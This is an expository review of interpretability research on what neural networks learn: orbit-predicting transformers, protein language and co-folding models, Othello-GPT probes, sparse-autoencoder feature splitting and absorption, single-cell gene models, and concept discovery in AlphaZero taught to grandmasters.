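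### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the original failure to assumptions built into the network. Vafa and colleagues' transformer divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own random starting vector, so the vectors initially held no information about which bins were next to each other. After training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these vectors with an $r^2$ of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A network that represents positions this poorly can hardly calculate distances accurately, let alone forces.

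Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with ordinary continuous coordinates. Small errors then built up over long forecasts, and they reduced this buildup by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training. These changes made the forecasts more accurate, but the network represented forces precisely only when they restricted its input to the two most recent positions. The table shows roughly how well linear probes did.

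| Known concept | Network sees 2 positions ($r^2$) | Network sees 100 positions ($r^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Size and shape of the orbit's ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given a long history, the network seems to fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue the curve, much as Kepler did before Newton explained orbits by gravity. This network also made the more accurate forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Better prediction therefore did not indicate a deeper theory.

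This reply shows that a general-purpose transformer can represent forces accurately, so the first result does not reflect a general limit of transformers. But the reply's result depends largely on restricting the input to two positions. By the equation above, a network given only those positions must compute the acceleration to predict the next one.

The Newtonian network may also have learned less than Newton's law. All the simulations used the same star, so the shortcut $a = k/r^2$ would be enough. The network also couldn't work out a star's mass from two positions, because measuring an acceleration takes at least three. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would do better in unfamiliar situations. But with a heavier star, I expect a network with a long history could do better, because it could estimate the star's mass from the earlier part of the orbit.

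Kepler's ellipses are correct for a planet alone with its star. They become an approximation only when something else acts on the planet, such as another large body passing nearby.

### Shortened proteins that keep their old shape

Similarly, the protein language model ESM-2 might predict contacts from the physics of folding or from statistics about which amino acids tend to occur together. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* after noticing a consistent error with isoforms, the different versions of a protein that cells can make from one gene. Some isoforms lack part of a compact folded region. The rest of the region probably can't keep its shape, because water-repelling amino acids that belong inside the protein are exposed.

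Zhang and colleagues collected 18 such isoforms and predicted their structures with AlphaFold2, which uses an alignment of related sequences, and with ESMFold and OmegaFold, which use language models. One isoform of human myoglobin lacks two helices. All three programs predicted that the rest of the chain has almost exactly the same shape as in the complete protein, to within about one ångström, leaving a cleft of exposed water-repelling amino acids. These predictions are probably wrong, but the researchers had no experimental structures of the isoforms to confirm it.

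To study what ESM-2 had learned without training a probe on known structures, they developed the categorical Jacobian. They replace the amino acid at position $i$ with each type $a$ in turn and record how ESM-2's score for every type $b$ changes at every position $j$:

$$J_{i,a,j,b} = f_{j,b}(x \text{ with } x_i = a) - f_{j,b}(x).$$

Here $x$ is the original sequence and $f$ gives the network's scores before they become probabilities. A protein with 300 amino acids requires 6,000 substitutions. After centring the values and making the table symmetric, they combine the 400 numbers for each pair of positions into one,

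$$c_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_{a,b} J_{i,a,j,b}^2},$$

and subtract the amount expected from how strongly each position responds in general. The pairs with the highest remaining scores are the predicted contacts.

The same calculation, applied to a standard statistical model of co-evolution, returns that model's own table of links between positions, so the two models can be compared directly. Across 1,431 proteins, an average of 80% of the top-scoring long-range pairs from ESM-2 were real contacts, compared with 67% for a statistical model fitted to each protein's relatives. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) replicated the Jacobian results.

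Zhang and colleagues then tested how much of a protein ESM-2 needs to predict contacts. They hid everything except two touching segments of 11 amino acids each, then gradually revealed more. Revealing the segments' neighbours restored the predicted contacts about 2.5 to 3 times as effectively as revealing random positions. The predicted contacts often returned abruptly. In the starch-binding protein SusD, ESM-2 predicted no contact between two helices with 13 neighbours revealed on each side, but predicted it fully with 14.

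ESM-2's contact prediction looks more like recognising a stored pattern than calculating how a chain folds. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model stores statistics about pairs of short sequence motifs, which different protein families can share. They don't rule out that it also recognises whole folds, but it doesn't need a whole fold to predict a contact.

A rough calculation suggests that such storage is feasible. Keeping a number for every pair of amino acid types at every pair of positions, for 20,000 families of proteins 256 amino acids long, would take

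$$20{,}000 \times \frac{256 \times 255}{2} \times 20^2 \approx 261 \text{ billion}$$

parameters. Keeping only about four contacts per position reduces this to 4 billion, close to the 3 billion at which ESM-2's improvement with size levels off. Sharing motifs between families would reduce it further. The agreement is suggestive, but a network needn't store one statistic per parameter.

If ESM-2 relies on stored statistics, it should do worse on proteins unlike those in its training data. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) tested 29 proteins that were released after ESM-2's training data and had no close match in a large sequence database. Precision was 30 to 36 percentage points lower than on proteins from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, although some of the drop may be due to harder targets. Contacts can be read from ESMC in the same ways. Its much larger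 training set should extend the range of proteins for which the statistics hold, but more data alone doesn't mean that the model has learned the physics.

### Renaming the amino acids

In *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, Batra and Keluskar (2026) tested the narrower claim that these networks calculate contacts from co-evolution alone. They renamed the amino acids consistently throughout a protein family, so that every alanine might become a tryptophan and every tryptophan a glycine. Positions that changed together before the renaming still do, so a standard co-evolution model predicts exactly the same contacts.

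ESM-2 kept only 1.5% of its predicted contacts, averaged over nine proteins, when amino acids were swapped arbitrarily. It kept 65.5% when the swaps stayed within groups of chemically similar amino acids. Larger versions of ESM-2 tolerated similar swaps better, but not arbitrary ones.

The result fits Zhang and colleagues' account, because a network that looks up statistics by motif can't find them once the letters have changed. But it doesn't show whether the network has stored statistics or learned physics. Alanine and tryptophan behave differently, so the renamed chain would probably not fold into the old shape, and a network that had learned the physics of folding should also stop predicting the old contacts.

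The comparison is somewhat unfair to ESM-2, which receives one renamed sequence, while the co-evolution model is fitted to the whole renamed family. MSA Transformer, a network that takes the family's alignment as input, is a fairer comparison. It kept 14.7% of its contacts, so it doesn't rely on the alignment's statistics alone either.

### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Co-folding models such as Boltz-2 predict how a protein binds a smaller molecule, its ligand. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested four such models on proteins with binding sites altered to disrupt binding. In the enzyme CDK2, they replaced the 11 amino acids whose side chains touch the ligand ATP. They also ran physics-based simulations to estimate how often ATP would remain bound.

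| Replacement for the 11 amino acids | Probability of being bound in the simulation | Co-folding predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | All four models place ATP in its usual position |
| Glycine, which has almost no side chain | 0.42 | All four keep ATP in the site |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the site | 0.00 | Two keep ATP entirely inside, and the others still favour the site |
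| Amino acids with contrasting size and polarity | 0.00 | ATP stays in the site |

The glycine test is weak evidence of a mistake, because the simulation suggests that ATP would still bind much of the time. The other two tests are much stronger evidence, and several of their predictions had overlapping atoms. Masters and colleagues found similar behaviour with another enzyme, MEK1, which was not in the models' training data. They also tested AlphaFold3 on 285 protein–ligand pairs. For each type of change, more than half of the ligands it had placed correctly in the natural protein stayed in place.

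The models' inputs help explain this. Most of the models rely on related sequences and known structures, and a search for these will probably return the same results after 11 mutations. The models also have to put the ligand somewhere, even if it wouldn't bind. But they could have placed it elsewhere on the protein or reported low confidence, and high confidence didn't reliably identify the good predictions.

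Changing the ligand instead gave mixed results. Masters and colleagues replaced ATP's negatively charged phosphates with positively charged groups, which the site should repel. With three of these groups, AlphaFold3 and Boltz-1 moved the ligand partly out, while the other two models hardly responded. In a different enzyme, adding a single methyl group to glucose made Chai-1 expel it, although the modified glucose stayed bound 81% of the time in the simulation. Reacting to a chemical change is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned the chemistry.

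These failures also limit what we can conclude from a feature that matches a known concept. A feature like the ones Migliorini and colleagues found in Boltz-2 could accurately mark a binding site in natural proteins without representing what makes a ligand bind there.

### Statistics are real structure too

Storing co-evolution patterns is more than memorisation. The patterns exist because of real contacts, so a model that learns them has learned something true about proteins. The same applies to the zinc-finger features that InterPLM found in ESM-2, even if the model has no representation of the forces between zinc and the protein chain.

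Such knowledge can help researchers find new molecules. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes earlier searches for ligands in which AlphaFold2's structures led to about as many good candidates as experimental structures did. Those searches used natural proteins, for which the statistics should hold, and judged the ligands with separate scoring methods inspired by physics.

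How much to trust a model's predictions should therefore depend on the input. The contacts ESM-2 predicts for a natural enzyme with many known relatives deserve considerable trust, whether or not the model has learned any physics, but those it predicts for a shortened isoform or an artificial protein with no relatives need independent evidence. For co-folding models, *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that accuracy depended strongly on similarity to the training data under every measure of success it used.

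### Tests that separate a law from a shortcut

A useful test needs an input for which the law and the shortcut give different answers, and an independent way to find out which answer is right. The table applies these two requirements to the cases above.

| Change to the input | Expected if the model uses the law | Expected if it uses the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| The star is twice as heavy | Acceleration doubles | Acceleration stays the same |
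| Something suddenly pushes the planet | The forecast recovers after a few new positions | A forecast based on the old ellipse stays wrong for longer |
| A protein loses part of a folded region | The rest unfolds or changes shape | The rest keeps its old shape |
| Bulky amino acids fill a binding site | The ligand leaves | The ligand stays |
| All amino acids get new names | The old contacts disappear | The old contacts disappear |

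The last test can't separate folding physics from stored motifs, however dramatic its result.

Unfamiliar inputs can also cause failures unrelated to the law, so each test needs an equally unfamiliar control that shouldn't change the answer. For a binding site, researchers could make the same number of mutations on a distant part of the protein's surface, choosing ones that leave its fold intact. A model that uses the chemistry should still place the ligand in the binding site after these mutations, but not after mutations that fill the site.

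Researchers could test the law inside the network by changing its internal values. If an orbit network represents distance, doubling that value while leaving the star's mass alone should cut the predicted acceleration to a quarter. Doubling the value for mass should double the acceleration. A network using $k/r^2$ would pass the distance test but fail the mass test.

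## What does it mean when a known concept is missing or only partly there?

A search for the star's mass in a network that had learned only $a = k/r^2$ would correctly find nothing. But a low match score can have other causes, and each needs a different follow-up test.

| Why the search failed | Example | Test that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| The network never learned the concept | The star's mass, when every training example has the same star | Try stronger methods, then check the network's output on inputs where the concept matters |
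| The method can't read the form in which the network holds it | AlphaZero's pawn concepts, if the sparsity penalty hid them | Relax the method, and run the relaxed version on a random network too |
| The network holds an equivalent in other terms | AlphaZero's version of Stockfish's total score, which allows for coming captures | Redefine the concept, search again, and intervene on the result |
| The human labels are wrong or incomplete | The Nudix box that Swiss-Prot had not labelled | Check the mismatches against a second source |

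Only the top row describes a real absence. No single test can establish it, but the case gets stronger as researchers rule out the other rows. The network's behaviour is a good place to start. If the network gives correct answers that depend on the concept, and does so on inputs where a shortcut would fail, it must hold something equivalent to the concept.

A low score can also be close to the best score possible. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained transformers to combine several simulated studies of one effect. To weight the studies properly, a network has to infer how much the true effect varies between them, which the input doesn't state. A probe for the studies' total weight (on a log scale) reached an $r^2$ of 0.64 on familiar data, but only 0.40 on data where random error in the individual studies mattered more. That looks like a concept the network had partly lost. Garg therefore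 compared each score with a floor, which is what simple parts of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that any method could do with the full input:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

From the familiar data to the new data, the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. $U$ was therefore 0.78 on the familiar data and 0.82 on the new data. The new data contained less information about the concept, but the network captured about the same share of that information.

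### The board that linear probes missed

The best-studied failed search comes from Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must enclose a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the enclosed discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input lists only the squares played, not the disc colours or the board position.

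The network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this. When Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

Such accurate play suggests that the network keeps some record of the board, so they fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly and nonlinear ones did well. A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) changed the labels to "mine" (belonging to the player about to move), "theirs" and empty. The table shows the share of squares that each kind of probe predicted correctly at its best layer.

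| Study | Probe | Labels | Random weights | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 73.3% | 79.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 74.6% | 98.3% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | – | 75.0% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Mine, theirs, empty | 37% | 99.6% |

(The 37% is a poor control, because calling every square empty would be right about half the time.)

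A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let $m$ be 1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let $p$ be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Then

$$\text{colour} = m \times p,$$

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can't compute this product from $m$ and $p$, just as it couldn't compute opposite-side castling. A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication itself, so part of its success came from translating the network's terms into the researchers' terms. A linear probe fitted only to positions with Black to move should have found the black discs, because they are all "mine" there.

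Labeling the discs "mine" and "theirs" also suits the task, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players and the network needs only one version of it. Nanda and colleagues found independent support for this labeling in the attention heads, some of which attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's.

Both teams edited the network's internal board and confirmed that the network uses it. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until the nonlinear probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting wrong and missed moves. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues used a simpler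 edit, adding the "mine" or "theirs" direction for a square at every layer, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

Li and colleagues concluded that the board representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". This description turned out to be wrong, yet their edits worked about as well as the later ones. A successful edit therefore shows that the network uses information tied to a concept, but not that it stores the information in the researcher's terms.

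Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" and give an example from gravity. A network that calculates Newton's law might store the square of the distance, $r^2$, instead of the distance, and neither choice is more correct. A linear probe for distance would then score below 1, even though a linear probe for $r^2$ would be perfect.

### How much of the board does 75% represent?

A probe can score 75% on the state of the board even if the network doesn't track changes of colour. Garg predicted the board from a summary of the moves that ignores these changes but records which squares the players have used, who placed each disc, and how long ago. Predictions from this summary were right for 80% of squares. A linear black/white probe on the network's activations was right for only 74.5%, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks colour changes. The linear probe for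 "mine" and "theirs" scored 98.6%, which is 92% of the way from the summary's score to a perfect score.

With the right labels, researchers have found the board in many other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports a successful linear probe on a one-layer transformer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and recovered the board layout without supervision with up to 99% accuracy.

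A search can also fail because researchers look for a direction they found somewhere else. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained a network on ordinary Othello and on a version with the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. The directions for the same board feature in the two games had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, no higher than chance. After the best rotation for each layer, the similarity was 0.98, but rotation is flexible enough that even random directions reached 0.68. Stronger evidence is that, given an ordinary game, the network made nearly perfect predictions for the scrambled one after a single rotation of its activations at almost any layer.

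Even "mine on C4" may not be the most basic unit. Linear probes use 192 separate directions, one for each of three states on 64 squares. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) fitted a probe that learns one vector $r_s$ per square and one vector $f_c$ per state, and combines them through a matrix $B$ calculated from the activations:

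$$\text{score}_{s,c} = r_s^\top B f_c.$$

This probe was also 99% accurate, with only 57.5% as many parameters as the linear probe. Edits made through it left almost no errors in the predicted moves. The separate directions may therefore be views of a single structure that combines squares with states.

### A rule of the game, or many local rules?

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* reports that the network uses many local rules, rather than a single mechanism, to work out which discs change colour, even though Othello's main rule fits in one sentence. One of these local rules pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if a player has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule doesn't depend on who owns B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. Other neurons detect particular lines of discs that make a move legal. There are 1,036 such patterns,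 and neurons in three of the network's layers detect 75.2% of them with an F1 above 0.99.

It is debatable whether this means the general rule is missing. Readers of the post pointed out that colour changes depend on earlier colour changes, so the obvious method takes up to 60 steps in sequence, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers. Any method that fits into eight layers has to do many checks in parallel, and would look like a list of unrelated rules if you examined one neuron at a time. This is a good objection to judging by the neurons' appearance alone. The rule that misfires is better evidence for heuristics, because an exact method wouldn't make errors that later layers have to correct.

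Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search by fitting a short decision tree to each neuron. In the layer where legal-move rules are most common, the trees predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons with an $r^2$ above 0.7. The researchers then removed the neurons for one pattern. When that pattern made a move legal, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern made the same move legal. These figures leave out the 12 playable squares nearest the centre, where the effect was less specific. The network uses these rules, but it clearly has other ways of finding legal moves. The other 1,135 neurons may also follow rules that the trees missed, because a tree with four levels can't express a rule with five conditions.

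Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board state. A simpler shortcut may often be enough when few squares are empty. The network still uses the board state in these positions, though, since editing its representation of the board changed the predicted moves as expected, leaving an average of 0.11 errors instead of 1.99.

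The network also has a general representation of whether a move is legal. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) fitted linear probes that separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, enclosing no discs, and moving out of turn. They haven't yet tested by intervention whether the network uses these distinctions. A researcher who looked for the concept "legal move" would find it, but might not find a single neuron or circuit that computes it.

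### Why a feature can be precise and still miss most examples

Linear probes recovered the Othello board state much better than single SAE features did. *Sparse autoencoders find only 9/180 board state features in OthelloGPT* gives its main result in its title, and *Evaluating sparse autoencoders with board game models* describes an earlier search that found a single feature with high precision and high recall for only 33 of 192 square states. The network does encode the board state, since linear probes recover it with 99% accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues could reconstruct most of the board by combining high-precision SAE features, so the SAEs also captured much of this information.

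A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can break a concept into pieces in two ways. In feature splitting, it divides the concept among several narrow features and has no general one. In feature absorption, it has a general feature, but that feature stays off wherever certain narrow features are on.

The SAE's training penalty on active features encourages absorption. For example, a chess piece is pinned when it can't move without exposing its king. Suppose the network's activations contain a direction $g$ for every pinned piece, plus a second direction $s$, at right angles to $g$, when the piece is a knight. A pinned knight then gives $g + s$. An SAE could represent this with two features of strength 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$, or with a single "pinned knight" feature with direction $(g+s)/\sqrt{2}$ and strength $\sqrt{2}$, which reproduces the same activations for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$.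 Training favours the smaller penalty, so the general "pinned piece" feature ends up inactive for knights, even though the network's activations still contain $g$.

The table shows how this affects match scores. In this invented example, the test positions contain 1,000 pinned pieces: 500 knights, 300 bishops, 150 rooks and 50 queens. Every feature is on only for pinned pieces.

| SAE | Feature | Pinned pieces it detects | Precision | Recall | F1 |
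|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With splitting | Pinned knight | 500 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| | Pinned bishop | 300 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| | Pinned rook | 150 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| | Pinned queen | 50 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| With absorption | Pinned piece (off for knights and bishops) | 200 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| | Pinned knight | 500 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| | Pinned bishop | 300 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
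| Either | Any of its features | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At a threshold of 0.5, only the "pinned knight" feature would count as a match for "pinned piece" in either SAE, although the features together detect every pin.

Absorption is harder to notice. The general feature's strongest examples would show pinned rooks and queens, so "pinned piece" would seem a reasonable name. But removing the feature would leave 80% of the pins untouched, and a researcher might conclude from the small effect that the network hardly uses pins.

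A linear probe for pins is the natural next test. If it scores well on all four kinds of piece, the network has the information and the SAE has split it. Training the probe on knights and bishops and testing it on rooks and queens would then show whether the network has a common direction for pins or separately represents cases that only humans group together.

Combining features is also a useful check, if researchers score the combination on new data and report how many features it needed. One of Lin and colleagues' chess features marks squares of the same colour as the player's king, with 100% precision and 8.6% recall. Splitting would explain the low recall if other features covered the remaining squares.

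### Gene regulation in single-cell models

The most detailed argument that a concept is really missing concerns neural networks trained on gene activity in individual cells. Biologists have long studied gene regulatory networks, which are maps of which genes switch which others on or off. A model that had learned such a network could help predict what happens when a drug or mutation disables a gene.

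*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) looked for gene regulation in two of these models, scGPT and Geneformer. The models' attention between genes reflected known protein interactions in the early layers and gene regulation in the late ones. If the study had stopped there, it could have reported that the models had rediscovered gene regulation.

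Kendiukhov then tested whether this structure helps predict the effects of disturbing a gene. Scores for pairs of genes reached an AUROC of 0.70, whether they came from attention or from plain correlations. Simple properties of individual genes reached 0.81 to 0.88, although such properties can't show which gene controls which. Adding the pair scores to these properties did not improve the predictions, and removing the attention heads associated with regulation did not make them worse. The results were similar in a second human cell line.

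Kendiukhov concludes that attention mostly captures co-expression, or which genes tend to be active together. Two genes controlled by a third will often be active together even if neither affects the other. A model trained to fill in missing gene activity can do fairly well using such patterns, much as ESM-2 can predict contacts from statistics without the physics of folding.

This is a better argument than a single failed probe because it includes a baseline, a test of added value and an intervention. It still leaves some room for the other explanations. A model could store information about regulation in its activations rather than its attention, and removing some heads may do no harm if others carry the same information. Part of the shortfall also came from the method, because analysing cells in different states separately improved the recovery of regulatory networks by up to 1.85 times.

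Later evidence fills some of these gaps. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) cites a companion study that applied SAEs to the same two models and found "organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic". The attention study has since appeared in *BMC Genomics*. Its new title, listed in *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?* (2026), covers only the narrower finding that attention scores for gene pairs add nothing to gene-level features when predicting the targets of a perturbation. The evidence for that finding is strong. The broader conclusion that these models did not learn regulatory networks is probably right but less certain, and it may not hold for newer models.

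A more direct test would be to silence a regulator in the model's input and compare how much the model's predictions change for the regulator's known targets and for genes that are equally co-expressed with it but not under its control. If the model had learned only co-expression, its predictions should change by about the same amount for both groups.

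## What can be learned from features that match no human concept?

Geneformer and scGPT, the two single-cell models that seem not to have learned gene regulation, have more than 50,000 features that match nothing in the biological databases. Unmatched features are also common in protein models such as ESM-2. In the chess network that Lomasov and colleagues studied, early layers encode human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy falls to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which drive the network's strong play. Some of the unmatched features may represent things that people don't know yet. After finding many human concepts in AlphaZero, McGrath and colleagues expected such systems to contain new ones that people could understand.

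A match score needs a label, so researchers need other evidence that an unnamed feature is credible. They can retrain the SAE and check whether the feature comes back, or change the feature and see whether the output changes in a specific way. The most demanding test is whether the feature helps another network or a person, such as a biologist predicting the result of an experiment, get something right that they previously got wrong.

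### Searching AlphaZero for new chess ideas

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) bases its search for concepts in AlphaZero on this last kind of test. It defines a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning that it is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant. In practice, each concept is a direction in one layer's activations, with as few non-zero weights as possible.

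The team first tried the method on known concepts. For each one, they looked for a direction that gives a higher reading when the concept is present, then checked how often this held in new positions. At layer 19, it held in 99% of the tests for concepts about pieces, but in only 76% for Stockfish's concepts. If a random direction would pass half of these tests, 76% is only about halfway between chance and a perfect score. Stockfish's concepts are also more complex, so they are probably closer to what the team hoped to discover.

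New concepts have no labels, so the team used AlphaZero's search to supply the contrast. In each position, the search prefers one line of play to the others. Let $z_t^+$ be a layer's activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ the activations after $t$ moves of a line that the search rated lower. The concept direction $v$ is the solution to

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t \le T,$$

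where $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the weights and $T$ is the length of the line. If AlphaZero chose a line because it makes the pieces more active, for example, a direction for piece activity would satisfy these constraints. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed. The team also added rejected lines that branch off one or more moves later, and left out pairs of lines that the search rated about equally. (Taken literally, a $v$ of all zeros satisfies every constraint, so a working version needs the readings to differ by some minimum amount.)

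Finding a direction that satisfies the constraints is not evidence of a concept. Layer 19 has 16,384 activations, and a single position supplies far fewer constraints than that, so a suitable direction would almost always exist even if someone had swapped the preferred and rejected lines at random. Any evidence for a concept therefore has to come from where the team looked and how they filtered the results.

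The researchers searched for concepts in positions from AlphaZero's own games where two versions of the network disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker. Using these positions favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late. To choose layers, they compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games. At layer 19, the activations spanned 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones, although the raw inputs spanned almost the same number (728 and 730). The difference of about 5% suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something extra, but this could include kinds of position that grandmasters understand and avoid.

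### Two filters, for teachability and novelty

The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), describes the filters in detail. For each candidate concept, the team collected prototypes, which are positions where the concept's direction separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. They then looked for a student, an earlier copy of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final network in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They found no such student for 97.6% of the candidates, which were therefore removed before the team could test whether a student could learn them.

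The student then trained on some of the prototypes, learning to copy the final network's move probabilities, and was tested on the rest. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, students reached a level that would have taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less.

This comparison shows that not just any lesson from a stronger player would have worked as well. It is less clear that students learned the particular concept, because those who studied prototypes also improved more on random positions than students who had trained on random positions. Prototypes may simply teach more about good chess in general. Teaching one concept and testing another would help distinguish the two explanations, because a student who had learned only the first concept should improve much less on the second.

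For the novelty filter, Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept direction from the main directions in human games, $u_i^h$, and again from those in AlphaZero's games, $u_i^a$:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_\beta \Bigl\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^h \Bigr\rVert^2 - \min_\gamma \Bigl\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^a \Bigr\rVert^2.$$

The score is positive if AlphaZero's games give the better reconstruction. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every number of directions $k$ tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first one, so out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

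"Novel" here means rare in grandmasters' games, as AlphaZero's network represents them. An idea that every grandmaster knows but rarely gets to use could therefore count as novel. The comparison may also be biased towards finding novelty, because the candidate directions came from AlphaZero's games.

### Teaching the ideas to grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first looked for the best move in each puzzle, then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's lines, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The concepts had no names, and nobody explained them to the grandmasters.

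| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 points |

Going from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15 is really a gain of 9 percentage points. The total of 36 to 48 puzzles per grandmaster appears to count the first batch twice, so each gain compares only 12 to 16 puzzles with a similar number of new ones.

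Together, the four went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). If every puzzle were an independent trial, a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Schut and colleagues report stronger statistics, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. Results improved for eight concepts, stayed level for three and got worse for two. Whole-number changes that match this pattern and the reported average have a standard error of at least 0.32, which puts the gain at most 2.7 standard errors from zero, instead of 7.

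The grandmasters probably did improve, but it is harder to tell what they learned, because no comparison group studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues, who call the study a proof of concept, acknowledge that the second phase may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to this than others.

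The scoring has a similar problem. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero chose it, so a player could score better by learning to predict AlphaZero's choices. Those choices aren't always the only right answers, as the differences between its training runs showed. A fairer score would use an independent engine to measure how much each move improved or worsened the player's position.

One published example shows how new the ideas are. The grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first put it on g5, which provoked Black into attacking it by moving a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The detour weakens Black's king, although it seems to gain nothing. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, but the same sacrifice loses without the pawn on h6.

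Strong players know about provoking weaknesses and about queen sacrifices, but the combination surprised the grandmaster, who called it "not natural". On this concept, the grandmaster improved from 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4. Schut and colleagues also used a graph to link the concept to the known concepts of gaining space and recapturing material. They admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The study is therefore decent evidence that people can learn from positions chosen in this way, but much weaker evidence that each direction $v$ represents one new idea.

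### Which features in a cell model have names?

In biology, researchers can use databases to count how many features match known concepts. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained SAEs on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT. For each feature, he took the 20 genes that activated it most strongly and used five databases to test whether they included more genes from some known process, pathway or interaction than expected by chance.

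| Model | Features | With at least one label | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer | 82,525 | 52.4% | 45% to 59% |
| scGPT | 24,527 | 31.0% | 29% to 34% |

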